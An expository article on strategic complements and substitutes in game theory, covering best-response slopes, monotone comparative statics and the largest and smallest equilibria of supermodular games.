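# Strategic complements and substitutes, and when Nash equilibria can be Pareto-ranked

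## What are strategic complements and strategic substitutes?

In game theory and economics, actions are strategic complements when a higher action by one party makes the others want to raise theirs, and strategic substitutes when it makes them want to lower theirs. When a petrol station raises its price, the station across the road has a reason to raise its own. When a mine ships more copper, the price falls, which gives rival mines a reason to ship less. Economists use the distinction to study competition between firms, bank runs, recessions and the funding of shared goods. It helps them work out which outcomes can last and how the actions in those outcomes compare, but on its own it is not enough to determine which outcome would be best for everyone.

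### A game with two players

A game consists of players, the actions each of them can choose, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone chooses. Take two players, 1 and 2. Each picks a number, x_1 or x_2, which is zero or more and can stand for hours of work, tonnes of output or anything else that comes in amounts. Write i for either player and j for the other. Player i's payoff is

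u_i = t_i·x_i − x_i²/2 + c·x_i·x_j + e·x_j

Each unit of player i's action yields a benefit of t_i, which equals 1 unless stated otherwise. The cost of acting, x_i²/2, rises faster as the action increases. The term c·x_i·x_j depends on both players' actions, while e·x_j depends only on the other player's. Both c and e can be positive, negative or zero.

Suppose player j has settled on some x_j. Player i's marginal payoff, meaning the gain from a small increase in x_i, is the derivative of u_i with respect to x_i, which is t_i − x_i + c·x_j. As long as this is positive, acting a little higher pays, and once it is negative, acting a little lower pays. The payoff therefore peaks where the marginal payoff is zero, and that point is player i's best response, the action that gives the highest payoff given what the other player does:

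x_i = t_i + c·x_j

If c is negative and x_j is large, the formula gives a negative number, so the best response is 0. The derivative of the marginal payoff with respect to the other player's action is called the cross-partial, and in this game it equals c. Actions are strategic complements when c is positive and strategic substitutes when c is negative.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others'. For c between −1 and 1, the two best-response equations have one solution, in which both players choose 1/(1 − c). This is 4/3 when c = 1/4. Both players might still gain if they changed their actions together. With c = 1/4 and e = 0, each gets 8/9 at the equilibrium but would get 1 if both chose 2. The combination (2, 2) Pareto-dominates (4/3, 4/3), meaning it gives every player at least as much and some player more. But (2, 2)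 is not an equilibrium, because the best response to 2 is 1.5.

The spillover, or externality, is the effect of the other player's action on your payoff while your own action stays fixed. Here it is the derivative of u_i with respect to x_j, which is c·x_i + e, so e affects the spillover but not the best response. If c stays at 1/4 and e changes from 0 to −1, both players still choose 4/3 because their best responses haven't changed. But each now gets −4/9, and the equal action that would suit them both best is 0, where each gets 0. Both would now gain by lowering their actions together, whereas before the change they would have gained by raising them.

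Published models separate the two in the same way. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) surveys games in which each player interacts only with linked neighbours. It adds to every payoff a separate function of the others' actions, which "can take any shape" without changing anyone's best response. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) uses a payoff almost identical to the one above and calls the corresponding term "pure externalities".

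The cross-partial is the rate at which the spillover changes as your own action rises, since differentiating the spillover c·x_i + e with respect to x_i gives c. It determines the slope of the spillover but not its level. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, note that a game with complements or substitutes must therefore have spillovers, at least locally. But a game can have spillovers without complements or substitutes. With c = 0 and e = 1, each player's action benefits the other, but neither player's best response depends on what the other does.

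### Four combinations of signs

Heifetz (2012), in *Cooperation and conflict, strategic complements and substitutes*, a textbook chapter, sorts games by both signs. An interaction is one of cooperation if every player always prefers the others to intensify their actions, and one of conflict if every player prefers them to hold back. Whether players want to intensify their own actions in reply is a separate matter. That makes four combinations, and suitable values of c and e produce each of them (the signs below hold as long as actions stay between 0 and 4):

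| Everyday case | Actions | Spillover | c | e | Equilibrium action | Equal action best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effort | complements | positive | 1/4 | 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Withdrawals from a shaky bank | complements | negative | 1/4 | −1 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Rival firms' output | substitutes | negative | −1/4 | 0 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Contributions to a public good | substitutes | positive | −1/4 | 1 | 4/5 | 4/3 |

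Whatever the sign of c, the players do too little in equilibrium for their joint good when the spillover is positive and too much when it is negative.

When people share the output of a common project, more effort by others raises what everyone gets to consume, so the spillover is positive. Cooper and John (1988) used this case in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* to explain how an economy can get stuck in a slump. Others' effort can also raise the return to your own if the inputs complement each other in production, as when two people carry a sofa and your effort is worth more when the other person lifts too. But people who already consume more thanks to others' effort value additional consumption less, so efforts are strategic complements only if the complementarity in production is strong enough to outweigh this effect. Potters and Suetens add that effort in a team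 can also be a strategic substitute, if the members' skills replace one another.

With the bank, the "higher" action is to withdraw. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank that puts deposits into long-term projects but lets customers withdraw early. An early withdrawer gets a fixed sum r for each unit deposited. Those who wait share whatever remains after it has grown by a factor R, so if a fraction f of deposits leaves early, each unit left in the bank pays R(1 − r·f)/(1 − f). If R = 2 and r = 1.2, waiting pays about 1.87 when a quarter of deposits leave, which is more than the 1.2 from withdrawing. When three quarters leave, waiting pays only 0.8, so a depositor who would have waited now prefers to withdraw. Other people's withdrawals hurt those who stay and also give them a reason to withdraw. When everyone runs, all depositors end up worse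 off than if the bank had never existed.

Withdrawals in the table's bank example are strategic complements only up to the point where the bank fails, which in these numbers is f = 5/6. Goldstein and Pauzner observe in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that the incentive to withdraw is strongest at that point. Beyond it, waiting pays nothing however many people run, while a longer queue lowers each person's chance of being paid before the money runs out.

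Competition in output is the simplest case. Suppose e = 0, c is negative, there are no production costs, and firm i sells its output x_i at the price t_i − x_i/2 + c·x_j. Its revenue is then exactly u_i. When its rival produces more, the price of every unit firm i sells falls, which is the negative spillover. The revenue from one more unit also falls, so firm i produces less.

Contributions to a public good can be strategic substitutes even though they benefit the other players. Suppose two neighbours each pay towards a flood wall that protects both of them, and each increase in the wall's height adds less benefit than the last. Your neighbour's contribution helps you, but it also reduces how much your own money would add, so you give less. In Bramoullé and Kranton's version of this game, where the two contributions are perfectly interchangeable, you cut yours by one unit for every unit your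 neighbour adds, until you give nothing.

People easily confuse the sign of the strategic interaction with the sign of the spillover, partly because the two match in textbook models of competition. Potters and Suetens point out that in those models quantities are strategic substitutes with a negative spillover, and prices are strategic complements with a positive one. To separate the two signs, they built laboratory games with quadratic payoffs that covered all four combinations.

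### Where the terms come from

The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1983 working paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1985. They wanted to explain how a firm's action in one market can help or harm it in another by changing its costs. If selling more in one market changes what it costs to produce for a second, competitors in the second market will adjust, and their adjustment may matter more than the original gain.

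For example, suppose firm A can sell any amount in market 1 at a price of 50. In market 2 it competes with firm B, and the price is 200 minus the two firms' combined sales. Each firm's total cost is half the square of its total output, so its marginal cost rises with output. In equilibrium, A and B each sell 50 units in market 2 at a price of 100, A sells nothing in market 1, and A earns 3,750. Now suppose the price in market 1 rises to 55. A increases its total output to 55 and sells 8 units in market 1, which leaves 47 for market 2. B responds by expanding its output to 51. The price in market 2 becomes 102, and A earns 3,721.50, which is less than it earned before the price in market 1 rose. A's profit falls because B expands. If B had stayed at 50, A could have earned 3,768.75.

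In the quadratic game, A's higher marginal cost corresponds to a lower t_1. Solving the two best responses gives x_2 = (t_2 + c·t_1)/(1 − c²), so when t_1 falls, player 2's action rises if c is negative and falls if c is positive. If outputs were strategic complements, B would cut its output, which would help A because a rival's output lowers A's price in either case. The sign of c therefore determines the direction of the rival's response, but whether that response helps A also depends on the spillover from the rival's action.

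This is why Bulow and colleagues defined their terms by marginal profitability. A firm plays more aggressively if it sets a lower price or a higher quantity. Products are strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm lowers the other firms' marginal profitability, and strategic complements if it raises it. The definition does not depend on how the other firms' total profits change.

Strategic complements and substitutes are easily confused with complementary and substitute goods, which are defined by demand. Goods are substitutes when a higher price for one sends customers to the other, as with butter and margarine. Suppose each of two sellers has no costs and sells 1 − p_i + d·p_j units at price p_i, where d is positive, so the goods are substitutes. Profit is p_i − p_i² + d·p_i·p_j and its cross-partial is d, so the sellers' prices are strategic complements. Vives and Vravosinos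 (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, treat price competition between such sellers as a classic case of strategic complements, though not every version of it qualifies. They also cite a 2019 study of Belgian manufacturing by Amiti and colleagues, which found strong complementarity in the pricing of large firms and none in that of small ones. Complementary goods can also be strategic complements, and Ohnishi (2011) lists coffee and sugar as an example. Quantities are not always strategic substitutes, since Bulow and colleagues show that they can be complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that each one per cent rise in price cuts sales by the same percentage.

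### Games with two actions

Many choices are not quantities, such as whether a depositor runs or waits, or whether a driver swerves, so the definition for these games cannot use derivatives. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, instead labels one action lower and the other higher. Actions are strategic complements if a player's gain from choosing the higher action rises when the other player switches from the lower action to the higher one, and strategic substitutes if it falls. With more than two players, the gain must change in the same direction when any one of the others makes this switch, whatever the rest are doing.

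This definition also applies to the quadratic game when the only actions are 0 and 1. The gain from choosing 1 instead of 0 is then t_i − 1/2 + c·x_j, since the term e·x_j is the same for both choices and cancels. When the other player switches from 0 to 1, this gain changes by c.

Two standard games, the stag hunt and chicken, show the two signs. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, counts both among the elementary models of dilemmas over shared resources. In a stag hunt, each of two hunters chooses to hunt either a hare, which one person can catch, or a stag, which takes both. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are typical.

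| Game | Other player's action | Your payoff, lower action | Your payoff, higher action | Gain from the higher action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | hare (lower) | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Stag hunt | stag (higher) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Chicken | swerve (lower) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Chicken | straight (higher) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the stag hunt, a hunter's gain from choosing stag over hare rises by 4 if the other hunter also chooses stag, so the actions are complements. There is one equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. Each hunter gets 4 in the first and 3 in the second, so the first Pareto-dominates the second and the two are Pareto-ranked. In chicken, a driver's gain from going straight instead of swerving falls by 2 if the other driver also goes straight, so the actions are substitutes. In each of the two equilibria, one driver goes straight and gets 4 while the other swerves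 and gets 1. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go straight, so the two are not Pareto-ranked.

In both games the gain changes sign, so the other player's choice changes what you want to do, but the definition does not require this. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0 while the defector gets 5. With cooperation as the higher action, the gain from cooperating is −1 against a defector and −2 against a cooperator, so the actions are substitutes. If the 5 is lowered to 3.5, the gain against a cooperator becomes −0.5 and the actions become complements, but both players defect in both versions.

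## How does the sign of the cross-partial fix the slope of best responses?

In the quadratic game the best response is x_i = t_i + c·x_j, so c is both the cross-partial and the slope of the best response. In other games the two numbers usually differ, but under mild conditions they have the same sign.

To see why, write x for a player's own action, y for the other player's action and u(x, y) for the player's payoff. Subscripts stand for derivatives, so u_1 is the marginal payoff, u_11 is the rate at which the marginal payoff changes as the player's own action rises, and u_12 is the cross-partial. Let b(y) be the best response to y. The marginal payoff is zero at the best response, whatever y is:

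u_1(b(y), y) = 0

When y rises, the left-hand side changes for two reasons. The rise in y changes it directly, at the rate u_12, and the player's own adjustment changes it at the rate u_11·b′(y). It has to stay at zero, so the two effects cancel, which gives

b′(y) = −u_12/u_11

If the payoff is concave in the player's own action, the marginal payoff falls as that action rises, so u_11 is negative and the slope has the same sign as u_12. The size of u_11 determines how far the player moves. Suppose u_12 = 0.3 and u_11 = −2. An extra unit of y raises the marginal payoff by 0.3 and an extra unit of x lowers it by 2, so the player increases x by 0.15 units. In the quadratic game u_11 = −1, so the slope is c.

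This argument needs a smooth and concave payoff and a best response strictly inside the range of possible actions, and each of these conditions can fail. In the quadratic game with c = −1/4, the best response to any x_j above 4 is 0, so its slope is zero although the cross-partial is still −1/4. If a salesperson's commission rate drops after the hundredth sale, the payoff has a kink there, and the best response may stay at 100 even when the other player's action changes quite a lot. If a firm does well with a small workshop or a large factory but badly with anything in between, its payoff is not concave, and its best response can jump from one to the other. If a firm can only buy whole lorries, its payoff has no derivative with respect to the number it buys.

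In these cases the best response stays constant or jumps as the rival's action changes. But if the cross-partial is positive everywhere, the best response never falls when the rival's action rises, and if the cross-partial is negative everywhere, the best response never rises. This can be proved without derivatives.

### An argument without derivatives

A payoff has increasing differences if, for any two of the player's own actions, the gain from choosing the higher over the lower never shrinks as y rises. When the player has only two actions, this is the previous section's definition of strategic complements, except that the gain may also stay the same.

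For smooth payoffs, increasing differences is equivalent to a non-negative cross-partial. The gain from moving to a higher action is the integral of the marginal payoff between the two actions, so when the other player's action y rises, the gain changes at a rate equal to the integral of the cross-partial over the same range. If the cross-partial is never negative, the gain can't shrink. If it is negative at some point, it is also negative nearby, so the gain from a small enough step there shrinks as y rises.

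This is the two-variable case of a theorem that Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, call Topkis's characterisation, after the mathematician Donald Topkis. The general version concerns supermodular functions. Take two points, such as (1, 3) and (2, 1), and form a low point from the smaller value of each variable, here (1, 1), and a high point from the larger values, here (2, 3). A function f is supermodular if the low and high points together always give at least as much as the original two:

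f(1, 3) + f(2, 1) ≤ f(1, 1) + f(2, 3)

Rearranging gives f(2, 3) − f(1, 3) ≥ f(2, 1) − f(1, 1), which is increasing differences. By Topkis's theorem, a twice continuously differentiable function on a product of intervals is supermodular exactly when all its cross-partials are nonnegative. The theorem doesn't restrict own second derivatives such as u_11, so the payoff doesn't have to be concave.

Now suppose a payoff has increasing differences and y rises from a low value L to a high value H. Let p be a best response to L and q a best response to H, and suppose that q is lower than p. The proof has two steps:

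- Against L, moving up from q to p gains at least zero, because p is a best response to L.
- By increasing differences, the same move gains at least zero against H. So p does at least as well as q against H, and is a best response to H too.

If each best response is unique, this is a contradiction, so q can't be lower than p. If there are ties, q must also be a best response to L, by the same reasoning in reverse. So the highest best response to H is at least as high as the highest best response to L, and likewise for the lowest. If the gain grows strictly with y, every best response to H is at least as high as every best response to L, even with ties. With decreasing differences, the same steps with L and H swapped show that best responses fall.

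Here is a case with indivisible actions. A bus company decides how many buses to run to a railway station in the evening, and the rail company decides how many trains stop there. The bus company's payoffs, in thousands, are:

| Buses | 1 train | 2 trains | 3 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Best response** | **0** | **2 or 3** | **3** |

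The company's payoff isn't concave in the number of buses, because the first bus always loses money (the company has to pay for the depot) and the second always makes some. Two and three buses are also tied as best responses when two trains stop. But each additional bus adds more to the payoff when more trains stop. As the number of trains rises, the first bus changes the payoff by −3, −2 and −1, the second by 2, 3 and 4, and the third by −1, 0 and 2. The payoff therefore has increasing differences, so the lowest and highest best responses never fall as the number of trains rises, although running exactly one bus is never a best response.

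Topkis's monotonicity theorem extends this to actions with several parts. It has an additional condition, which is that the payoff must be supermodular in the parts of the player's own action. Suppose a restaurant chooses evening hours a and lunchtime hours b, and a theatre next door puts on y shows. The restaurant's payoff is

(1 + y)·a + b − a²/2 − b²/2 − a·b/2

More shows raise the return to evening hours and don't change the return to lunchtime hours, so no cross-partial between the restaurant's hours and the shows is negative. But evening and lunchtime hours use the same staff, so more of one lowers the return to the other. When y goes from 0 to 1, the best evening hours rise from 2/3 to 2, and the best lunchtime hours fall from 2/3 to 0. If the last term were +a·b/2, both would rise. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, split the response into a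 direct effect on each part of the decision and an indirect effect through the other parts. The condition on the player's own action makes the indirect effect reinforce the direct one.

### The same proof for a single decision

The proof also holds when y is something nobody chooses, such as the weather or the price of steel, or something set by an outsider, such as a tax rate. If the gain from a higher action grows with y, the best action rises with y. Economists call such results monotone comparative statics. Comparative statics means comparing the best choice before and after something changes, and it is monotone when the choice only moves in one direction.

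For example, suppose a monopolist has a unit cost k, charges a price p and sells D(p) units, where D falls as p rises. Profit is (p − k)·D(p). If k rises by a pound, the firm loses a pound on every unit it sells, so it loses less at a higher price, where it sells fewer units. The best price therefore never falls when the cost rises, whatever the shape of the demand curve. Finding the best price by setting the derivative to zero would require assuming that profit is concave in the price, which this argument does not need.

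The sign of a cross-partial determines how a player's action responds to a parameter as well as to a rival's action. Yildiz's MIT lecture slides, *Supermodular Games* (2024), use a model by Peter Diamond in which people search for trading partners. Someone who puts in effort a gets θ·a·g(m) − a²/2, where θ is the value of finding a partner, m is everyone else's average effort and g is an increasing function. The best response is θ·g(m), so people search harder when others do or when partners become more valuable. The first effect depends on the payoff's cross-partial in a and m, and the second on its cross-partial in a and θ.

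The parameter can be something other than a number, such as whether output is chosen by a monopolist or by a planner who maximises the total surplus of the firm and its customers. An extra unit of output is worth its price to the planner. The monopolist gets the same price but must also accept a lower price on all its other units, so the gain from producing more is always larger for the planner. The proof therefore works with the monopolist in place of L and the planner in place of H, and the monopolist never produces more than the planner would.

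With several products, Topkis's theorem would require both the monopolist's profit and the planner's surplus to be supermodular in the outputs, so that the products reinforce each other. Amir and Rietzke show that only one objective needs to be supermodular, provided it lies between these two or is one of them. An objective lies between two others if any move to a higher action that raises the lower objective also raises it, and any such move that raises it also raises the higher objective. So if the planner's surplus is supermodular, and raising any one output lowers the monopolist's revenue from its existing sales, the monopolist makes no more of any product than the planner would. They use the same method to compare a tax with a subsidy. The payoff with no policy lies between the payoffs under the two policies, so only it needs to be supermodular.

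### Why the condition is sufficient but not necessary

Best responses can slope upwards even if the cross-partial is negative in places. If we multiply player i's payoff by 1 + x_j in the quadratic game with c = 1/4 and e = 0, the best response is still 1 + x_j/4, because the factor is always positive and player i can't affect it. But the cross-partial is now 5/4 − x_i + x_j/2, which is negative whenever x_i is larger than 5/4 + x_j/2. For example, when x_j = 0, raising x_i from 2 to 3 lowers player i's payoff by 1.5 in both games. Raising x_j to 1 reduces this loss to 1.25 in the original game but increases it to 2.5 in the new one.

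Multiplying the payoff by a positive factor g(y) doesn't change the sign of the cross-partial at the best response. The new cross-partial is g·u_12 + g′·u_1, and u_1 is zero there. The new u_11 is g·u_11, so g cancels in the slope formula. For a smooth payoff with a single interior peak and negative u_11 there, the only cross-partial that matters for the slope is the one at the peak.

If a payoff has several peaks, the sign of the cross-partial at each peak isn't enough to tell whether the best response rises or falls with y. The best response can jump between two peaks, and it jumps up if the gain from moving to the peak with the higher action grows with y. That gain grows when the integral of the cross-partial between the two peaks is positive. The cross-partial could be positive at both peaks but negative enough between them that the best response jumps down as y rises.

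Milgrom and Roberts say that supermodularity is a cardinal concept, while their analysis of supermodular games is ordinal. The cross-partial depends on the size of payoff differences, but a player's best response depends only on how they rank their own actions, given what the others do. So a condition equivalent to upward-sloping best responses would have to be stated in terms of rankings.

Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found one. A payoff has the single-crossing property if, for any two of the player's actions and any rise in y:

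- if the higher action is at least as good as the lower one before the rise, it is at least as good afterwards
- if the higher action is strictly better before the rise, it is strictly better afterwards

Increasing differences requires the gain from the higher action to grow as y rises. Single crossing only requires that a positive gain stay positive and a zero gain not become negative, so the gain can shrink from 5 to 1 or from −1 to −3. Multiplying a payoff by a positive function of y never changes the sign of a gain, so the modified quadratic game still satisfies single crossing. The earlier proof still works because it used only the signs of the gains.

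Shannon and Milgrom also proved a converse. If best responses rise with y for every set of actions the player might have available, the payoff must have the single-crossing property. To see why, suppose the property fails for some pair of actions and only those two are available. Then a rise in y either makes the player switch from the higher action to the lower one, turns a strict preference for the higher action into a tie, or breaks a tie in favour of the lower one. In each case the set of best responses moves down.

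### Taking logarithms

Vives and Vravosinos note that single crossing has no test in terms of derivatives, and checking every pair of actions is tedious. For positive payoffs, though, log-supermodularity is a sufficient condition that can be checked by calculating the cross-partial of the payoff's logarithm. A positive payoff is log-supermodular if its logarithm is supermodular. With one's own action and one rival's action y, this means that the ratio of the payoff from a higher own action to the payoff from a lower one never falls as y rises. If the ratio starts at 1 or more, it stays at 1 or more, so the payoff has the single-crossing property.

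Milgrom and Roberts apply this to firms that compete on price. A firm with unit cost k and price p earns (p − k)·D, where D now depends on every firm's price. The logarithm of its profit is log(p − k) + log D. Other firms' prices appear only in the second term, so the cross-partial of log profit equals that of log D. It is zero or more if the elasticity of the firm's demand, meaning the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by one per cent, doesn't increase when a rival raises its price. Milgrom and Roberts find that this holds for most of the demand functions economists commonly use, including linear, logit and constant-elasticity-of-substitution demand. They also mention Jennifer Reinganum's model of firms racing to patent an invention, which isn't supermodular with its original payoffs but is with their logarithms.

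Logit demand shows what the logarithm adds. Suppose two firms with no costs compete for 1,000 customers, and firm 1's share is 1/(1 + e^(p_1 − p_2)).

| Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit at a price of 4 | Firm 1's profit at a price of 5 | Change | Share of profit kept | Firm 1's best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 90 | −100 | 47% | 1.57 |
| 2 | 477 | 237 | −240 | 50% | 2 |

When firm 2's price is higher, firm 1 loses more profit by raising its own price from 4 to 5, so firm 1's profit doesn't have increasing differences. But firm 1 keeps a larger share of its profit, as log-supermodularity requires, and its best price rises with firm 2's.

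A strictly positive cross-partial is sufficient, but not necessary, for an interior best response to rise strictly. Suppose the payoff is x·(1 + (y − 1)³) − x²/2, where y is between 0 and 2. The best response, 1 + (y − 1)³, rises strictly with y, but its slope is zero at y = 1 because the cross-partial, 3(y − 1)², is zero there. Orrillo (2026), in *Strictly Speaking*, found the same gap for logarithms in a 2005 model by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz of auctions in which bidders pay with securities such as shares in a project. The 2005 paper treated a strict ratio condition as equivalent to a strictly positive cross-partial of the logarithm, and Orrillo gives a counterexample to a lemma that relied on this. The paper's ranking of securities by the revenue they raise still holds, although Orrillo needs an additional regularity condition for first-price auctions.

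### What the weaker conditions give up

Economists still use increasing differences, even though single crossing is more general, partly because sums of payoffs with increasing differences also have increasing differences. Sums of payoffs with single crossing may not have single crossing. Suppose a player doesn't know which of two equally likely situations they are in. In one, the gain from the higher action is −1 if the rival acts low and −3 if the rival acts high. In the other, it is 2 in both cases. Each situation satisfies single crossing, but the expected gain is 0.5 if the rival acts low and −0.5 if the rival acts high, so the player's best response falls when the rival moves from low to high. Quah and Strulovici, in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, worked out exactly when sums keep single crossing.

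Log-supermodularity is more robust to uncertainty. Yildiz gives a theorem by Susan Athey which implies that a player's best response still rises with the rival's action if the payoff is log-supermodular jointly in both players' actions and the unknown state, and the rival's action doesn't affect the state's probabilities.

A condition weaker than single crossing is enough when the player can choose any action within a range. Shannon and Milgrom's converse relies on the player facing any set of actions, including sets of just two. Within a range, some pairs don't matter, because an action between them beats the higher one anyway. Quah and Strulovici's *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* therefore applies the single-crossing test only to pairs in which the higher action is, before y rises, at least as good as everything between the two. It calls this condition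 interval dominance and proves that it is enough for the best action to rise on every interval of available actions.

Their example is a firm that has to choose its capacity before it knows what demand will be. To turn it into a game, suppose the firm makes cartridges for another company's games console. It sells them at a fixed price of 1 and pays 0.25 for each unit of capacity. If the console maker produces little, the firm can sell 10 cartridges, which cost 0.25 each to make. If the console maker produces a lot, the firm can sell 12, but the two companies compete for the same chips and each cartridge costs 0.65. The firm's profits are:

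| Capacity | Few consoles | Many consoles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.7 |

A capacity of 14 is as good as 8 when there are few consoles but worse when there are many, so single crossing fails. Interval dominance places no condition on this pair, because 10 beats 14 when there are few consoles. The best capacity rises from 10 with few consoles to 12 with many.

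Quah and Strulovici also give a derivative test. Let f be the payoff before y rises and g the payoff afterwards. Interval dominance holds if g′(x) ≥ α(x)·f′(x) for some positive function α(x) that never falls as x rises. They use this test to show that a more patient decision-maker stops a project later. Suppose a mine earns 10 in its first year, loses 20 to flooding in its second, and earns 25 in its third. An impatient owner, who values money in each year at 0.4 times money in the year before, gets 10 by closing after one year, 2 after two and 6 after three, so he closes after one. A patient owner, who uses 0.9 instead of 0.4, gets 10, −8 and 12.25, so he closes after three. Single crossing fails here as well, since two years of mining is better than none for the impatient owner and worse than none for the patient one. But the patient owner's weight on each year's cash flow, relative to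 the impatient owner's, grows with the year, and this relative weight serves as α.

Increasing differences implies single crossing, which implies interval dominance, but neither converse holds. In *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, Sobel (2019) replaces increasing differences with interval dominance in the definition of a supermodular game and shows that best responses still rise with the other players' actions. Sobel uses this to extend Milgrom and Roberts's main theorem, but calls the extension small and doesn't know of an economic application in which it provides a new insight.

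## How are the equilibria arranged when actions are complements?

If best responses never fall when the other players choose higher actions, the game has at least one equilibrium. If it has several, there is a largest and a smallest. Every player's action is at least as high in the largest equilibrium as in any other, and at least as low in the smallest. The number of equilibria in between depends on how steeply the best responses rise.

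Here is a game with three equilibria. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and player i's payoff is

u_i = x_i·g(x_j) − x_i²/2, where g(x) = 3x² − 2x³

Player i's marginal payoff is g(x_j) − x_i, so their best response is g(x_j). As x_j rises from 0 to 1, g(x_j) also rises from 0 to 1, slowly near the ends and quickly in the middle. The cross-partial is g′(x_j) = 6x_j(1 − x_j), which is positive except at 0 and 1, where it is zero.

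In equilibrium the two players must choose the same action. If player 1 chose less than player 2, player 1 would be responding to the higher action and so would choose more than player 2, a contradiction. Equilibria therefore satisfy x = g(x), which rearranges to x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) = 0. The equilibria are (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1).

### Tarski's theorem

Most games have equations that are harder to solve, but a theorem about increasing functions still guarantees a largest and a smallest equilibrium. Let x now stand for a combination of actions, one for each player, and let B(x) be the combination of everyone's best responses to x. An equilibrium is a fixed point of B, where B(x) = x. One combination is above another if every player's action is at least as high in it. If best responses never fall when others act higher, B is increasing, meaning that B(x) is above B(y) whenever x is above y.

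Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that an increasing function from a complete lattice to itself has a largest and a smallest fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound (the smallest element at least as large as all of them) and a greatest lower bound. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, are a complete lattice. If we leave out 1, an increasing function may have no fixed point. For example, (1 + x)/2 is increasing but is always greater than x when x is below 1.

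Tarski's proof is short:

- Collect every combination x for which B(x) is above x. The collection contains at least the lowest combination of all. Let u be its least upper bound.
- Each x in the collection is below u, so B(x) is below B(u). Since x is below B(x), it is also below B(u). So B(u) is above everything in the collection, and because u is the lowest combination with that property, u is below B(u).
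- Applying B to both sides, B(u) is below B(B(u)). This puts B(u) in the collection, so B(u) is below u. Hence B(u) = u.

Every fixed point is in the collection, so u is the largest. Turning the order upside down gives the smallest.

The proof never uses continuity, so it also covers indivisible actions and best responses that jump. When players have several best responses to the same actions, we can let B pick each player's highest one. In any equilibrium x, each player's action is one of their best responses, so B(x) is at least as high as x and the equilibrium is in the collection. The largest fixed point of this B is therefore the largest equilibrium. Picking each player's lowest best response instead gives the smallest equilibrium.

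Donald Topkis proved in 1979 that supermodular games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium. In a supermodular game, each player's payoff has increasing differences between their own action and everyone else's, and is supermodular in the components of their own action if it has several. The definition also requires each player's set of actions to be a complete lattice and payoffs to satisfy mild continuity conditions, which ensure that best responses exist.

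### Iterating from the top and from the bottom

We can find the largest equilibrium with a simple procedure, although Tarski's proof doesn't provide one. Everyone starts at their highest possible action, switches to their highest best response to the others' actions, and repeats. Actions can't rise in the first round, because they start at the maximum. In the second round, everyone is responding to actions no higher than before, so their best responses can't rise either, and the same holds in every later round. Actions also never drop below any equilibrium, because the highest best responses to actions at or above an equilibrium are also at or above it. So the actions fall until they settle at the largest equilibrium. Starting from the lowest actions and using the lowest best responses leads up to the smallest.

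In the quadratic game with c = 1/2, suppose that actions can go from 0 to 4. The best response to x_j is 1 + x_j/2, and each player's action changes as follows:

| Round | From the top | From the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 |

Both sequences converge to 2, so the largest and smallest equilibria coincide and the game has only one.

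The two limits can also differ. Take the bus company from the previous section, and suppose that the rail company's best response is one train if no buses run and two trains otherwise. If the process starts at three buses and three trains, the rail company cuts one train, and the process stops at three buses and two trains. If it starts at no buses and one train, neither company wants to change. These two outcomes are the largest and smallest equilibria, and two buses with two trains is a third equilibrium between them.

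Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 5 uses the same two sequences to bound much more than the equilibria. In the quadratic game, a player who knows only that the other's action is between 0 and 4 has no reason to choose anything above 3. Moving up from 3 to 3.5, for example, lowers the player's payoff even if the other plays 4, and by increasing differences the loss is at least as large if the other plays anything lower. So 3 strongly dominates 3.5, meaning that it is strictly better whatever the other player does. In the same way, 1 strongly dominates everything below it. If both players work this out, each knows that the other will choose something between 1 and 3, and the same reasoning then narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2.5. These ranges are the rows of the table.

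The theorem is that in any supermodular game, every strategy that survives this repeated elimination lies between the smallest and the largest equilibrium. Three other kinds of prediction then have to lie there too, because they only use strategies that survive:

- Rationalizable strategies are best responses to some belief about the others, where the belief only gives weight to strategies that are themselves rationalizable.
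- In a mixed equilibrium, players choose at random between actions, with probabilities that make every action they might take a best response.
- In a correlated equilibrium, the players receive possibly related signals, such as private recommendations from a mediator, and each does best by following their own signal if the others follow theirs.

If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, all of these predictions coincide. Milgrom and Roberts show that this is true of price competition with linear, logit or constant-elasticity-of-substitution demand. They also prove that learning can't take players outside the bounds in the long run if, after some date, each player sticks to actions that make sense given what the others have done recently. Best-responding to the last round and Bayesian learning both meet this condition.

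However, the bounds can be uninformative, as Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge. In the game with g, the smallest equilibrium is the lowest possible combination of actions and the largest is the highest, so Theorem 5 rules out nothing.

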